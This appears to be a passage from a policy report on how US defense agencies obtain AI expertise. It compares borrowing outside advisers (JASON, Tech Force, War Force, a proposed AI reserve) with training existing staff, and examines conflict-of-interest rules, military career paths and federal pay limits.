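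The department can have several models to choose from and still depend on one contractor. For example, it can run ChatGPT and Grok inside the Maven Smart System but still need Palantir to connect them to its data and to repair and modify the software.

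## The case for borrowing outside experts, from Cold War science advisers to AI fellowships

An agency that depends on a contractor can still ask someone else whether the contractor's claims are true. Supporters of borrowing experts think a government mostly needs a way to reach the best ones when a hard question comes up. Employing them all year would be expensive, and they would probably learn less in a secure government office than at a university or a frontier developer.

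The United States government borrowed outside experts for much of the Cold War. Scientists and engineers advised it on missiles, spy planes and nuclear tests, then went back to their laboratories. Their record is the best evidence that borrowing AI experts can work, provided those experts are in a similar position.

### From a question to a decision

In 1953 the Air Force was making slow progress on Atlas, a missile designed to reach the Soviet Union. The specifications required it to carry a heavy atomic warhead and land within about 1,500 feet of its target, an accuracy that no guidance system of the time could achieve. Trevor Gardner, an aide to the Air Force secretary, asked the mathematician John von Neumann to lead a committee of scientists and engineers to work out whether such a missile was feasible.

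Von Neumann also advised the nuclear weapons program, so he knew that hydrogen bombs would soon be much lighter. A lighter bomb needs a smaller rocket, and a hydrogen bomb destroys such a large area that a miss of two or three miles makes little difference. Few people could have connected these facts to missile design, because the facts about the bombs were secret and the bomb designers and missile builders worked for different organizations. In February 1954 the committee recommended relaxing the accuracy requirement, redesigning Atlas and creating a new organization to run the project. The Air Force made Atlas its top priority that spring, put General Bernard Schriever in charge, and had its first missiles ready for use in 1959.

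President Eisenhower got similar help in 1954, when he asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel on the danger of a surprise attack. One of its groups, led by Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, took up a Lockheed design for a high-altitude spy plane that the Air Force had turned down. Land and Killian went to Eisenhower in November, before the panel had finished its report, and that month he approved the plane, which became the U-2. If they had needed the Air Force's agreement first, the plane might well never have been built.

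After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower brought an existing group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Killian recalled that Eisenhower, near the end of his life, called the scientists one of the few groups in Washington who seemed to be there to help the country and not themselves.

The Pentagon had its own advisers. The Defense Science Board dated from 1956, and around 1960 a group of mostly younger physicists formed JASON. Its members spent several weeks each summer on classified problems, chose new members themselves, and could turn down a study.

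JASON's best-known study shows how little control advisers have once their report is finished. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that bombing North Vietnam was slowing the movement of troops and supplies to the South. JASON members studied the question that summer and concluded that the bombing had had no measurable effect on the North's ability to support the war. As an alternative, they proposed a barrier of sensors and mines across the supply routes. McNamara ordered work on the barrier that September. Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail, and computers in Thailand used the signals to identify targets. Both the traffic and the bombing continued. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner told National Public Radio, in a report carried by WUWF, that the sensors still laid the groundwork for modern electronic warfare.

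Members could also raise questions that nobody had asked them. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts that in 1967 some of them heard a senior officer suggest occasionally using a nuclear weapon in Vietnam. Four members then studied the idea and found that nuclear weapons would bring little military advantage there, while American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons and retaliated with them. The study probably did not change a decision, because there is little sign that the government was close to using nuclear weapons. A 1995 JASON study had a clearer effect. It concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, and President Clinton endorsed a complete test ban within days.

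The advisers needed clearances to do this work, since von Neumann could not have corrected the requirements for Atlas without secret information about bombs. They also needed access to someone with the power to act. Most had a university salary, so they could tell a general that his requirement was wrong without risking their careers. Many of the older ones knew the technology firsthand because they had helped to build the first atomic bombs.

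### How the advisers lost influence

Officials did not always welcome advisers who were free to disagree with them. Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee publicly criticized President Nixon's plans for missile defense and a supersonic airliner, and in 1973 he abolished the committee. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had sponsored JASON for decades but dropped it in 2002, after the group refused to admit members the agency had picked. Another Pentagon office took over as JASON's sponsor.

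That office's successor tried to end the arrangement in 2019. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reported that the department might still seek JASON's advice, but other agencies also hired the group through the same contract, so ending it would have cut off the several million dollars a year JASON needed to operate. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019) saw a wider trend against independent advice, noting that the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee.

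JASON survived because it had other supporters. The National Nuclear Security Administration kept it running for a year, and members of Congress from both parties protested, according to Aftergood (2019), in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*. Congress then told the Pentagon to keep using the group. The Pentagon requested no money for it the following year, and the House added $3 million for its overhead, as FAS later reported. An advisory group with several customers is evidently harder to close than one that serves only the president.

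### JASON and the Pentagon's boards in 2026

JASON now has about 70 members, who meet at least four times a year. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a government notice from May 2026, gives August 27 as the end of MITRE's contract to manage the group. To keep the research unbiased, the department planned to let only federally funded research centers and similar university centers compete for the next contract. It is not clear who has managed JASON since August.

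The group still takes on awkward subjects. Congress asked it how long the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons last, which affects how urgently the country needs to make new ones. JASON completed the study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), in March. It found that the cores are "aging slowly" and that the changes do not cast doubt on how the weapons perform today, according to Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which wants to make new cores, tried to withhold even the unclassified summary from the public, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). The findings do weaken the case for urgent production, as that campaign group argues, although JASON also encouraged the agency to keep building the capacity to make cores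 in case of later problems. An agency that sponsors a secret study of an AI model could be tempted to withhold it in the same way.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, founded in 2016, brought in business leaders such as Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. The department later adopted several of the board's recommendations, including a move to large-scale cloud computing and a set of ethical principles for military AI, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). By January 2026, the department's new AI strategy no longer mentioned those principles (Defense One, 2026).

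That same month Hegseth merged this board with the Defense Science Board. The War Department (2026) presented the merger as ending an era of overlapping groups that delayed results. The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board had 33 members by late May, according to RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026). The Air Force keeps a separate scientific board and named 14 members to it in July (Smith, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*, 2026).

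The merged board has studied the use of generative AI, so it could in principle advise on frontier models. But the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, decides what it studies, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's website. The board could have checked his claim that Anthropic could disable Claude only if he had requested a review of his own memorandum. Its members also can't count on staying, since Hegseth dismissed the members of the department's advisory boards in 2025, as Lloyd Austin had done in 2021. JASON is smaller than the Pentagon's system of boards and has less formal standing, but it is better placed to give unwelcome advice.

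### Where the comparison with physicists breaks down

The Cold War advisers were less disinterested than Eisenhower remembered. Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge sat on von Neumann's committee just after founding a company, and the Air Force then hired that company to direct the technical work on the missile program the committee had recommended. The Air Force barred the company from making the missiles' hardware, but rivals and members of Congress still objected for years. In 1960 the Air Force set up a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, to take over much of the work.

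Still, Ramo and Wooldridge were exceptions in a field where the government owned the weapons laboratories and paid for most of the research. In AI, the people who know the most about training frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and many hold shares or options whose value a government decision could raise or lower.

US law deals with conflicts of interest mainly by keeping people away from particular decisions. It is a crime for federal employees to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. The rule also covers "special government employees", whom an agency expects to use for no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay. They may keep their outside salaries, whereas a company generally may not pay a full-time official for government work. An agency can waive the ban on taking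 part, for example if the financial interest is too small to matter.

Under these rules, an OpenAI engineer with stock options could teach analysts how models fail but could not help the Pentagon choose between ChatGPT and Grok. Before the engineer could test a competitor's model, an ethics lawyer would have to decide whether the result could affect the value of those options. Selling the options would solve the problem, but not many people will do that for a few months of public service. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) makes this point in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in November 2025, and adds that restrictions on work after government could affect people's careers long after a brief tour.

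People who own no company shares are easier to borrow. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and nonprofits can lend staff to the government and share the cost of their salaries, but companies cannot. LawAI's suggested sources of experts include academia, federally funded research centers such as MITRE and RAND, and specialist nonprofits such as Redwood Research. These experts are the closest equivalents of the university physicists who advised the government during the Cold War. They can test any model they can access, but few have recently trained a frontier model.

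In January 2017, JASON gave the Pentagon a report on AI that described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as a small research area that was not advancing rapidly and deserved only modest funding. The report was sensible about the unreliability of neural networks, and many researchers at the time would have agreed with all of it. But the design behind today's language models appeared within six months, and companies developed it into general-purpose systems. A panel with more people from the leading companies might have seen this coming sooner, though its members would also have had more to gain from predicting it.

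A good panel would probably need both kinds of expert. Academics and nonprofit researchers could write the conclusions, while company researchers gave evidence and answered questions without a vote. This would keep people who own shares in AI companies out of the final judgment. It would work only if the panel's members knew enough to notice when a company witness left something out.

### Fellowships and two-year tours

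Advisory panels can answer officials' questions, but fellowships let experts work alongside officials all year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, usually for a year, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. The sponsor normally pays the fellow, not the office. This avoids the conflict of interest that a company salary would create, but the sponsor's donors may have conflicts of their own. In 2023 Politico criticized the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows who work on AI in Congress and federal agencies, because its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to AI developers. Horizon disputed the criticism.

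Agency fellowships have been small. The US Digital Corps, through which the General Services Administration hires people early in their careers and lends them to other agencies, took 70 fellows in 2024. It graduated its largest class so far in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, a broader hiring drive, brought in about 250 people in a year.

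The US Tech Force is much more ambitious. OPM announced it on December 15, 2025, and aims to recruit about 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of one to two years. It pays $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Its first 29 partner companies include OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Palantir, but not Anthropic. The companies can nominate employees, provide training and mentors, and consider former members for jobs.

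Company employees who join must take unpaid leave or resign. The program expects that they can keep their unvested shares and options, but it leaves companies to review the details case by case, and each agency's ethics office may have to do the same. LawAI's *US Tech Force* warns that this uncertainty will probably matter most for senior engineering managers, who have the most money at stake. The program plans to recruit most, perhaps all, of those managers from its partner companies.

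Recruitment has been slower than planned. OPM chooses a pool of candidates, but each agency has to hire, clear and pay for its own. By May agencies had hired roughly 200 people, of whom 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June, and in November Scott Kupor, OPM's director, put the number at about 500, half the goal for the first group. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) describes complaints about slow onboarding and the legal preference for veterans, which one official said had made hiring difficult. An OPM spokesperson said the program would reach its goal.

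An earlier program suggests that choosing good candidates is easier than getting agencies to hire them. OPM also selected the finalists for the Presidential Management Fellows program, and agencies decided whether to hire them. Over the ten years before the program ended in 2025, about half of the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and many took so long to hire that candidates may have taken other jobs. Tech Force's hiring rate is already about the same, if its target is the right basis for comparison, but agencies still have to pay for every new engineer from their own budgets.

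In June 2026 the Pentagon and OPM launched War Force to add hundreds of engineers to Tech Force's 1,000. Recruits serve two years, extendable to four, and earn about $126,000 to $197,000. DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort* reports that applicants had until July 17 and had to be US citizens able to obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*, a defense official said that some recruits would work directly with military units and that the CDAO would use the program extensively. As federal employees, recruits fall under the same conflict-of-interest law as Tech Force members. Kupor's November figures did not include a separate count for War Force.

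Both programs mainly supply engineers. Tech Force lists AI implementation, application development, data modernization and digital services among its projects but doesn't explicitly mention testing frontier models. LawAI thinks it should, partly because that work could attract better candidates. For now, even 1,000 recruits might do little to help the offices that most need research-level understanding.

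In June 2025 the Army borrowed four technology executives by making them lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They were to serve about 120 hours a year on reserve pay while keeping their civilian jobs.

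The Army said it would keep the four away from business involving their employers, which is difficult when they advise on technology in general. Palantir was already a large Army supplier, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon that summer. If an executive advises the Army to buy more commercial software, Palantir can benefit without being mentioned. Their 120 hours also amount to only three working weeks, which is enough time to give an opinion on a plan but rarely enough to test a system.

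### A reserve for emergencies

LawAI's plan for borrowing experts centers on emergencies, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI agent that spreads across networks. Its main proposal is a national AI reserve corps of experts whom the government has vetted and cleared in advance. They would train together, serve for short periods as special government employees, and receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI suggests that the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology could host the corps.

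It argues that keeping hundreds of specialists permanently on staff at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and that the most current knowledge is outside government anyway. The cost argument is weaker if an agency needs only a few dozen people with research-level understanding. The argument about current knowledge is stronger, particularly for a new kind of incident involving a model released the month before. Advance preparation matters because even the faster ways of hiring outsiders routinely take three to six months, according to LawAI.

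The government has since adopted part of the idea. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave OPM 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government. On December 1, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment site by mistake. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) describes screenshots of the site obtained by the Washington Sun. Volunteers with clearances would keep their jobs and advise the Department of Defense during emergencies, probably as special government employees, but never on matters involving their own employers. OPM was still working out the detailed conflict rules with federal ethics officials, so the reserve has not begun open recruitment.

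The rule about employers is sensible, but it means that if Claude failed during an operation, reservists from Anthropic could not advise on it. Anthropic's engineers would still have to help, as representatives of the company, and reservists would question what those engineers told the government. Researchers from a rival developer could do this well if officials were willing to accept their conflict of interest.

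Companies may also be reluctant to release people during a crisis, when they need them most. LawAI acknowledges this and suggests paying some experts a retainer to be available immediately. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, from the advocacy group ARI, notes that the reserve has neither its own funding nor a basis in law, so a new president could drop it. ARI wants Congress to establish a similar reserve by statute. The history of the President's Science Advisory Committee supports that suggestion, though JASON's history shows that Congress may also have to provide the money.

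### What stays behind

Critics of short tours say people leave just as they become useful. A War Force engineer might spend months learning how a unit stores its data, build a tool the unit comes to rely on, and leave before anyone else can maintain it. The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by about 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, so there may be fewer colleagues to take over.

Defenders reply that knowledge of frontier models goes out of date anyway, so an agency gains more from a newcomer every two years than from an expert who stays for ten. This is a good argument for rotating the people who test new models, but a weaker one for rotating those who maintain software or manage suppliers, whose knowledge of an agency's data, contracts and past mistakes stays useful for much longer. JASON avoided most of the problem by leaving a written report, which officials could use after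 the people who wrote it had left.

LawAI suggests two ways for the government to keep more of what Tech Force members learn. The president could let people who complete the program take permanent federal jobs without competing against the public, a right that former Peace Corps volunteers already have. If that right lasted three years, members could work in industry and then return. Agencies could also send their own staff to the partner companies for a year or two. Both ideas would cost little, although the exchange would put more officials in close contact with the firms that supply their agencies.

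The other main objection is to that contact. Many of Tech Force's partners sell to the agencies it serves, its managers come largely from those companies, and its members may hope to work for them afterwards. Unpaid leave stops the salary but doesn't remove the hope of a job. The law doesn't cover familiarity either. An engineer who has used one company's tools for years will tend to recommend them, perhaps for good reasons.

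Permanent officials can leave for a supplier too, so hiring them does not remove the danger. Agencies can limit it by having someone from outside the partner companies write the requirements for a purchase and make the final choice. They could also check whether teams with Tech Force members later buy more from the members' former employers than similar teams without them do.

According to Wolfram, Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a "band aid" and thought the government should do more. Someone inside an agency has to notice a weakness before anyone can call in a volunteer, and more than a thousand people have left CISA, which looks for such weaknesses in civilian networks. Tech Force could help fill those gaps if enough of its members stay. The first members started in spring 2026, so those on two-year terms will not have to decide until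 2028 whether to stay.

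## The case for training people already in service

People already in service know their agency's work, which a borrowed engineer has to learn. Supporters of training think agencies should find staff with technical skills, give them jobs that use those skills, and teach everyone else enough to work with AI. The Department of Defense's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force*, from 2019, proposed combining recruiting with training, since even leading technology companies struggled to hire and keep AI specialists. A year later, the department's *DoD AI Education Strategy* put training first because the department did not expect to hire enough experts.

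### The Pentagon's "hidden" AI workforce

In 2021, Gehlhaus and colleagues argued that the Defense Department already had more people with AI skills than its leaders realized, and was failing to find or use them. The researchers, from MITRE and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed 31 people, 21 of them from the Army and the Air Force. They used the interviews and job advertisements to identify 12 civilian occupations in which AI specialists were likely to work. Federal personnel records for 2020 showed about 157,000 people in those occupations, a fifth of the department's civilian employees.

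The list includes computer scientists, mathematicians, mechanical engineers, contracting officers and purchasing agents. The largest group manages information technology. Gehlhaus and colleagues defined the AI workforce broadly because they think that putting AI into use requires buyers and managers as well as programmers. They could not say how many of the 157,000 had AI expertise, so the figure is more useful for deciding where to look for experts than for counting them. They also had no comparable records for people in uniform.

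Narrower searches found far fewer people. The Army used software to scan résumés, personnel files, job descriptions and code repositories, and identified a "data workforce" of about 27,000 soldiers and civilians. In its 2020 strategy, the Department of Defense estimated that it had fewer than 1,000 AI engineers in uniform and between 1,000 and 10,000 who were civilians, and fewer than 1,000 AI researchers in each group. Those rough estimates included people who only had the potential to learn the work. The Marine Corps, which leaves most of its research to the Navy, considered two of its civilians to be research scientists with AI expertise.

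These counts use different definitions, and all of them predate ChatGPT. They make it plausible that the department has many programmers and analysts whose skills it doesn't use, but they give little reason to expect that many of these people understand frontier models at the research level.

Everyone the team asked agreed that the department had more AI talent than it realized. This is weak evidence, because the team found interviewees partly through its own contacts and referrals from earlier interviewees. The interviewees' specific stories are more convincing. Some enlisted members had learned to program in their own time, then found few posts where they could use the skill. Some civilians with AI skills did not know their official occupation, because managers often hire into whatever post is vacant and funded. Offices that needed an AI expert usually found one by asking around.

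After interviewing more than 25 people in 16 organizations, CSET reported in a 2023 update that the services' ways of tracking digital skills had grown further apart. The Army and the Air Force were adding skill codes to existing specialties such as operations research, which applies mathematics to military decisions. Officers could also use internal job websites to add digital skills to their personnel records, and the services could search those skills along with officers' degrees and skill codes. CSET thought the websites were still too immature for the services to find everyone with digital skills. Agencies were making little use of the data scientist occupation that OPM had introduced in 2021. The Marine Corps had put its plan for an AI career field on hold for more than two years.

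Part of the difficulty is that a service has a limited number of posts, so if it creates 200 jobs for AI specialists, some other group has to give up 200. Interviewees called the resulting resistance "billet anxiety" (a billet is a post). The Navy created a robotics specialty for enlisted sailors, but only after what one interviewee called a fight, and it expected the specialty to have no more than a few hundred posts.

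### Why military careers discourage technical depth

Officers normally change assignments every two or three years, moving among operational units, schools, teaching jobs and headquarters. Promotion boards then compare their records. Interviewees told Gehlhaus and colleagues that an officer needed warfighting experience to advance. Officers who are repeatedly passed over for promotion usually have to leave, so a second tour in machine learning can end an officer's career if they take it instead of a command.

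The services rotate officers through different assignments because they fill nearly all their senior posts from within, and a future general needs to have seen a lot of the force. But officers lose technical skill when they rotate out of technical work, and the loss is unusually large in AI because the field changes so fast. An officer who leaves an AI team for a three-year command will miss several generations of models and may never get another technical assignment.

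One officer CSET interviewed was willing to risk his career to stay on an important digital project, but his community made him a department head anyway. Another did not expect to be promoted for work that was helping the whole service, and said a promotion board would consider the file for 13 seconds.

Rotation also removes the people who protect technical work. A senior officer who championed one digital project moved on, and the replacement changed its scope to suit new priorities. An interviewee who had left the usual career path for a technology job had gone three years without a mentor, because former mentors were encouraging but did not know what to advise.

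### AI literacy courses

The 2020 strategy gave each of its six groups of staff a different course of study. Training started with senior leaders and the teams that deliver AI tools, and the first pilot, in October 2020, enrolled 84 people who buy equipment or write requirements for it. The department planned to train technicians once they had the computing tools to practice on, and ordinary users when they received an AI product. The department left out its AI researchers, whom it considered well educated already.

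The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, later ran pilots that served thousands of employees and ranged from executive education for generals to coding bootcamps, according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD*. The CDAO then opened the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's online learning library to the whole department. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon teams with MIT on artificial intelligence, big-data education* described the goal as a baseline understanding of AI and reported that most participants in an earlier pilot found the material relevant.

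The Air Force paid for a more careful study. In January 2021 it signed an agreement with MIT to develop a program that could eventually serve the public as well as military staff, according to The Tech's *Researchers develop AI education program* (2023). MIT staff built six- to 12-month courses for leaders, developers and users. Developers had a five-day, hands-on class with a research scientist, while users mostly worked through online material at their own pace. Some leaders spent three days programming and testing ideas with autonomous robots.

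The researchers used questionnaires and interviews to follow 230 members of the Air and Space Forces during an 18-month pilot. MIT News' *Program teaches US Air Force personnel the fundamentals of AI* reports that participants liked the practical work and wanted more examples from their own jobs. It calls the program effective, but the results it describes are learners' opinions of the courses. It reports no test of whether they later did their jobs better, and the researchers' own colleagues had built the program. The researchers planned to add knowledge checks to the self-paced courses in the next round.

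The 2020 strategy had proposed stronger measures, including tests before and after each program and the share of graduates working in jobs that involve AI. That share would show whether the department was using the people it trained, but calculating it requires a list of those jobs, and GAO found in 2023 that the department did not have a complete one. Test scores would be easier to collect, but a multiple-choice test on neural networks would be a poor measure of whether an analyst can catch a chatbot's mistake.

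Users need to know how their particular system fails. CSET cites F-35 pilots, who already learn what each warning light means and how to respond. With some AI training, a pilot could notice when an AI system was operating outside the conditions its designers expected. With much more training, the pilot, a tester or a buyer could recognize before takeoff that the system's training data did not match the real world. A general course on AI is unlikely to teach either skill.

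Training can easily lag behind a product, as it did with the GenAI.mil platform. When the platform opened in December 2025, military staff had many questions about how to use it in their daily work, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). The 2020 strategy had called for training users on each product as it arrived.

Congress has started to ask for proof of proficiency as well as attendance at training. In 2022 it required training in how to buy AI. A House draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would require AI literacy of civilian buyers, and those in critical posts would have to demonstrate proficiency. Completing a course or earning a certificate would not be enough on its own. ARI notes that the draft leaves the department to define AI literacy and decide how demanding the proof should be.

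### Training engineers and technicians

Few service members need to become engineers, and how many should is disputed. In *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, Cruickshank (2023), a researcher at West Point, compares AI skills to battlefield medicine, where every soldier learns emergency care, medics know more, and only a few people are surgeons. Similarly, most soldiers would use AI, fewer would be technicians who maintain it, and fewer still would have a master's degree and build tools for their units. Cruickshank would train more technicians before more experts, because experts are expensive to train and he thinks they would lose their skills if the military seldom needed them. He suggests placing some experts in the Army Reserve, where a civilian job could keep them in practice.

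This is a good plan for many of the AI systems the military had in 2023, such as software that recognizes vehicles in images. A technician could retrain that kind of model when the terrain or the enemy's equipment changed. But the companies that build frontier models control most of the training, so a technician working with one would probably spend more time testing new versions and maintaining the software that connects the model to military data. The course would have to give more time to those tasks.

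The Army has built several routes into technical work. Its AI Integration Center sends junior officers to Carnegie Mellon University for a master's degree in a field related to AI, and trains technicians in Python programming, cloud computing and simple changes to machine learning models. Both groups then take a posting meant to use what they learned. In 2021, Gehlhaus and colleagues found practical problems with the degree program. The Army's approval deadline fell after the university's application deadline, and it was unclear whether graduates would get another AI job after their first posting.

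A permanent specialty could fix the second problem. On October 31, 2025, the Army created 49B, a specialty in AI and machine learning for officers. Officers with a few years' service could apply in January and early February 2026, and those chosen were due to change specialty by October 1. They receive graduate-level training and practice in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). The Army did not say how many officers it wanted, and the size of the first group does not appear to be public.

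The Army has found volunteers this way before. After it created a cyber branch in 2014, about 700 officers applied to transfer and it chose 20% of them, or roughly 140 (MilitarySpot, *Army identifies Soldiers for New Cyber Branch*, 2015). The number of applicants supports the idea that some technical people are in the wrong jobs, although an application is better evidence of interest than of skill.

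Warrant officers may suit technical work better than commissioned officers. They rank between enlisted members and commissioned officers, and can usually spend a career in one specialty without competing for the same command posts. On October 2, 2026, the Army's first 10 robotics warrant officers graduated from a 19-week course at Fort Bragg that covered coding, drones, defenses against drones, and navigation without GPS. Slayton (2026) reports in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* that they finished by designing, printing and programming a new robotic system under field conditions.

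That final exercise is better evidence of ability than a satisfaction survey, but it concerns robots, and most of the course has little to do with frontier models. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* that the graduates will also advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems. The acting Army secretary has ordered posts for robotics technicians in all units that need them, and the Army has considered opening the AI specialty to warrant officers too. Cohen (2024) reported in *Air Force eyes picking first cyber warrant officer cohort this summer* that the Air Force, which had gone decades without warrant officers, planned to choose new ones for cyber and information technology in the summer of 2024.

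The other services had narrower routes when CSET's researchers studied them. The Navy used operations research degrees as its closest measure of AI skill. It tracked Naval Postgraduate School graduates to offer them suitable jobs, but the group was small and the Navy shared it with the Army and Marine Corps. The Marine Corps wanted teams of specialists who could travel to units that needed them, an arrangement it already used for scarce intelligence skills.

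For enlisted members, the main opportunities were online coding courses and a few places in units where service members write software. More enlisted members wanted those places than the units could take, and officers often had priority. ARI proposes that every service create an AI career track that would let uniformed and civilian staff move between jobs without falling behind in promotion.

### Whether trained people stay

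The military may be paying to train people who will leave for companies, which also value AI skills. This risk is small for literacy courses, since basic knowledge of chatbots is not scarce, and much larger for a master's degree in machine learning. The Department of Defense accepted the risk in its 2020 strategy. It expected some trained people to leave for industry and considered that a benefit to the country, because it would ease the national shortage of AI workers. This is reasonable for the country as a whole, but it doesn't help a unit that loses its only engineer.

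The interviews suggest that poor use of skills drives people out at least as much as the prospect of higher pay. One person told CSET that technical people left when they arrived at a command where no one knew what to do with them. That person's organization had surveyed its members and concluded that people stayed for the quality of the work, not the money. In another survey, officers in one specialty were much more likely than others in their service to name poor access to data and computing as a major reason to leave.

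This evidence is limited because CSET gives no retention rates, and a survey of people who stayed can miss those who left for a better salary. The interviews took place between October and December 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so they cannot show how people respond to what AI companies have offered since.

When the military pays for people's education, it can require them to serve for a set period afterward. This delays their departure, but the benefit depends on which jobs they do during that period. If an officer owes four years and spends two of them commanding a company, the Army gets two years of AI work in return for the degree. A dedicated specialty such as 49B could increase the benefit by keeping officers in AI jobs while they serve the time they owe. MITRE's *Designing a New Narrative to Build an AI Ready Workforce* (2020) argues that a willingness to remove cultural barriers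 to staff development would keep people beyond that time.

ARI wants the government to pay for graduate degrees in AI in return for a period of government service, as CyberCorps does for cybersecurity students. This would recruit people before industry offers them much more than the government can, but they might still leave for industry when their obligation ended.

Bonuses could make staying more attractive. In 2021 the Air Force was introducing a programming test with extra pay, similar to its pay for foreign languages. A year later, an interviewee in another digital job told CSET that the job carried no bonus. Neither account shows how many people extra pay would keep. The Army could find out whether its AI specialty makes officers leave sooner by tracking the officers it chose and similar applicants it turned down. It would need to record their jobs as well as whether they stayed, because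 an AI officer who stays in the Army but stops working on AI is also a loss.

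## Whether agencies can pay, hire and clear experts in time

Agencies seldom have anyone on staff who has trained a frontier model, so they have to recruit. If an agency can't pay enough, or takes so long to hire and clear candidates that they accept other jobs, it won't get in-house experts, even if the arguments for having them are sound.

### The ordinary pay scale

Most white-collar civil servants are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with 10 steps each. The starting grade depends on the job and the candidate's education and experience. The government adds a local supplement, 33.94% in the Washington area, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026). By law, the total cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists that level at $197,200.

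The cap holds the top steps of the pay scale to the same salary. In Dallas, the last three steps of grade 15 all pay $197,200, so a senior engineer can move up two steps without a raise, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). Members of the Senior Executive Service, who run large programs and offices, can earn up to $228,000, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-ES* (2026).

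*The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), illustrates entry-level pay with a fictional data science graduate, Maya, who has spent two years building machine learning models. The Pentagon advertises a job at grade 7 for $55,000, while a mid-tier technology company offers her $145,000 plus shares and a signing bonus. The federal figure is realistic, since grade 7 starts at $54,857 in Dallas and ARI says someone like Maya typically can't start higher without a master's degree. ARI gives no source for the company's offer. Even grade 9, where people with a master's degree often start, begins at $67,100 in Dallas, less than half the company's offer.

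But Tech Force pays its mostly early-career recruits at least $150,000, slightly more than Maya's company would pay before shares and bonus. The government can evidently pay a junior engineer a competitive salary when it decides to, so Maya's offer is low partly because of how the Pentagon chose to fill the job.

Legal limits on pay matter more at senior levels. In a RAND study summarized by ARI, private-sector recruiters agreed emphatically that federal pay is too low, and one said their company pays software engineers more than any federal grade 15 employee or senior executive may legally earn. These recruiters mostly meet people who want private salaries, so they may underestimate how many would accept less, but that doesn't affect the one recruiter's comparison with the legal maximum.

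The pay gap is probably widest for people who train frontier models. Exact comparisons are difficult because companies rarely publish what they pay individual researchers, and much of that pay is in shares whose value can change quickly. A large permanent staff of experts would be costly, and LawAI thinks legal pay ceilings would probably rule it out.

### Ways to pay more

Agencies can pay up to 25% on top of salary to keep a highly qualified employee who is likely to leave, and can repay up to $60,000 of an employee's student loans, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. For someone at the $197,200 cap, the retention payment could add $49,300. OPM reminds agencies in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* that most such payments do not need its approval. An agency does need approval for a special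 rate, which raises pay for a whole group, such as its AI staff.

The Pentagon also has a separate personnel system for civilian cyber staff, the Cyber Excepted Service, under which it can pay a supplement for particular jobs in particular places. In *DoD Cyber Excepted Service Labor Market Analysis*, Knapp, Beaghley and colleagues (2021) recommended committing to a five-year schedule for adjusting the supplement and suggested larger increases for jobs with both a shortage of workers and a big salary gap. This could matter for AI staff because the department lists its AI work roles in its catalog of cyber jobs.

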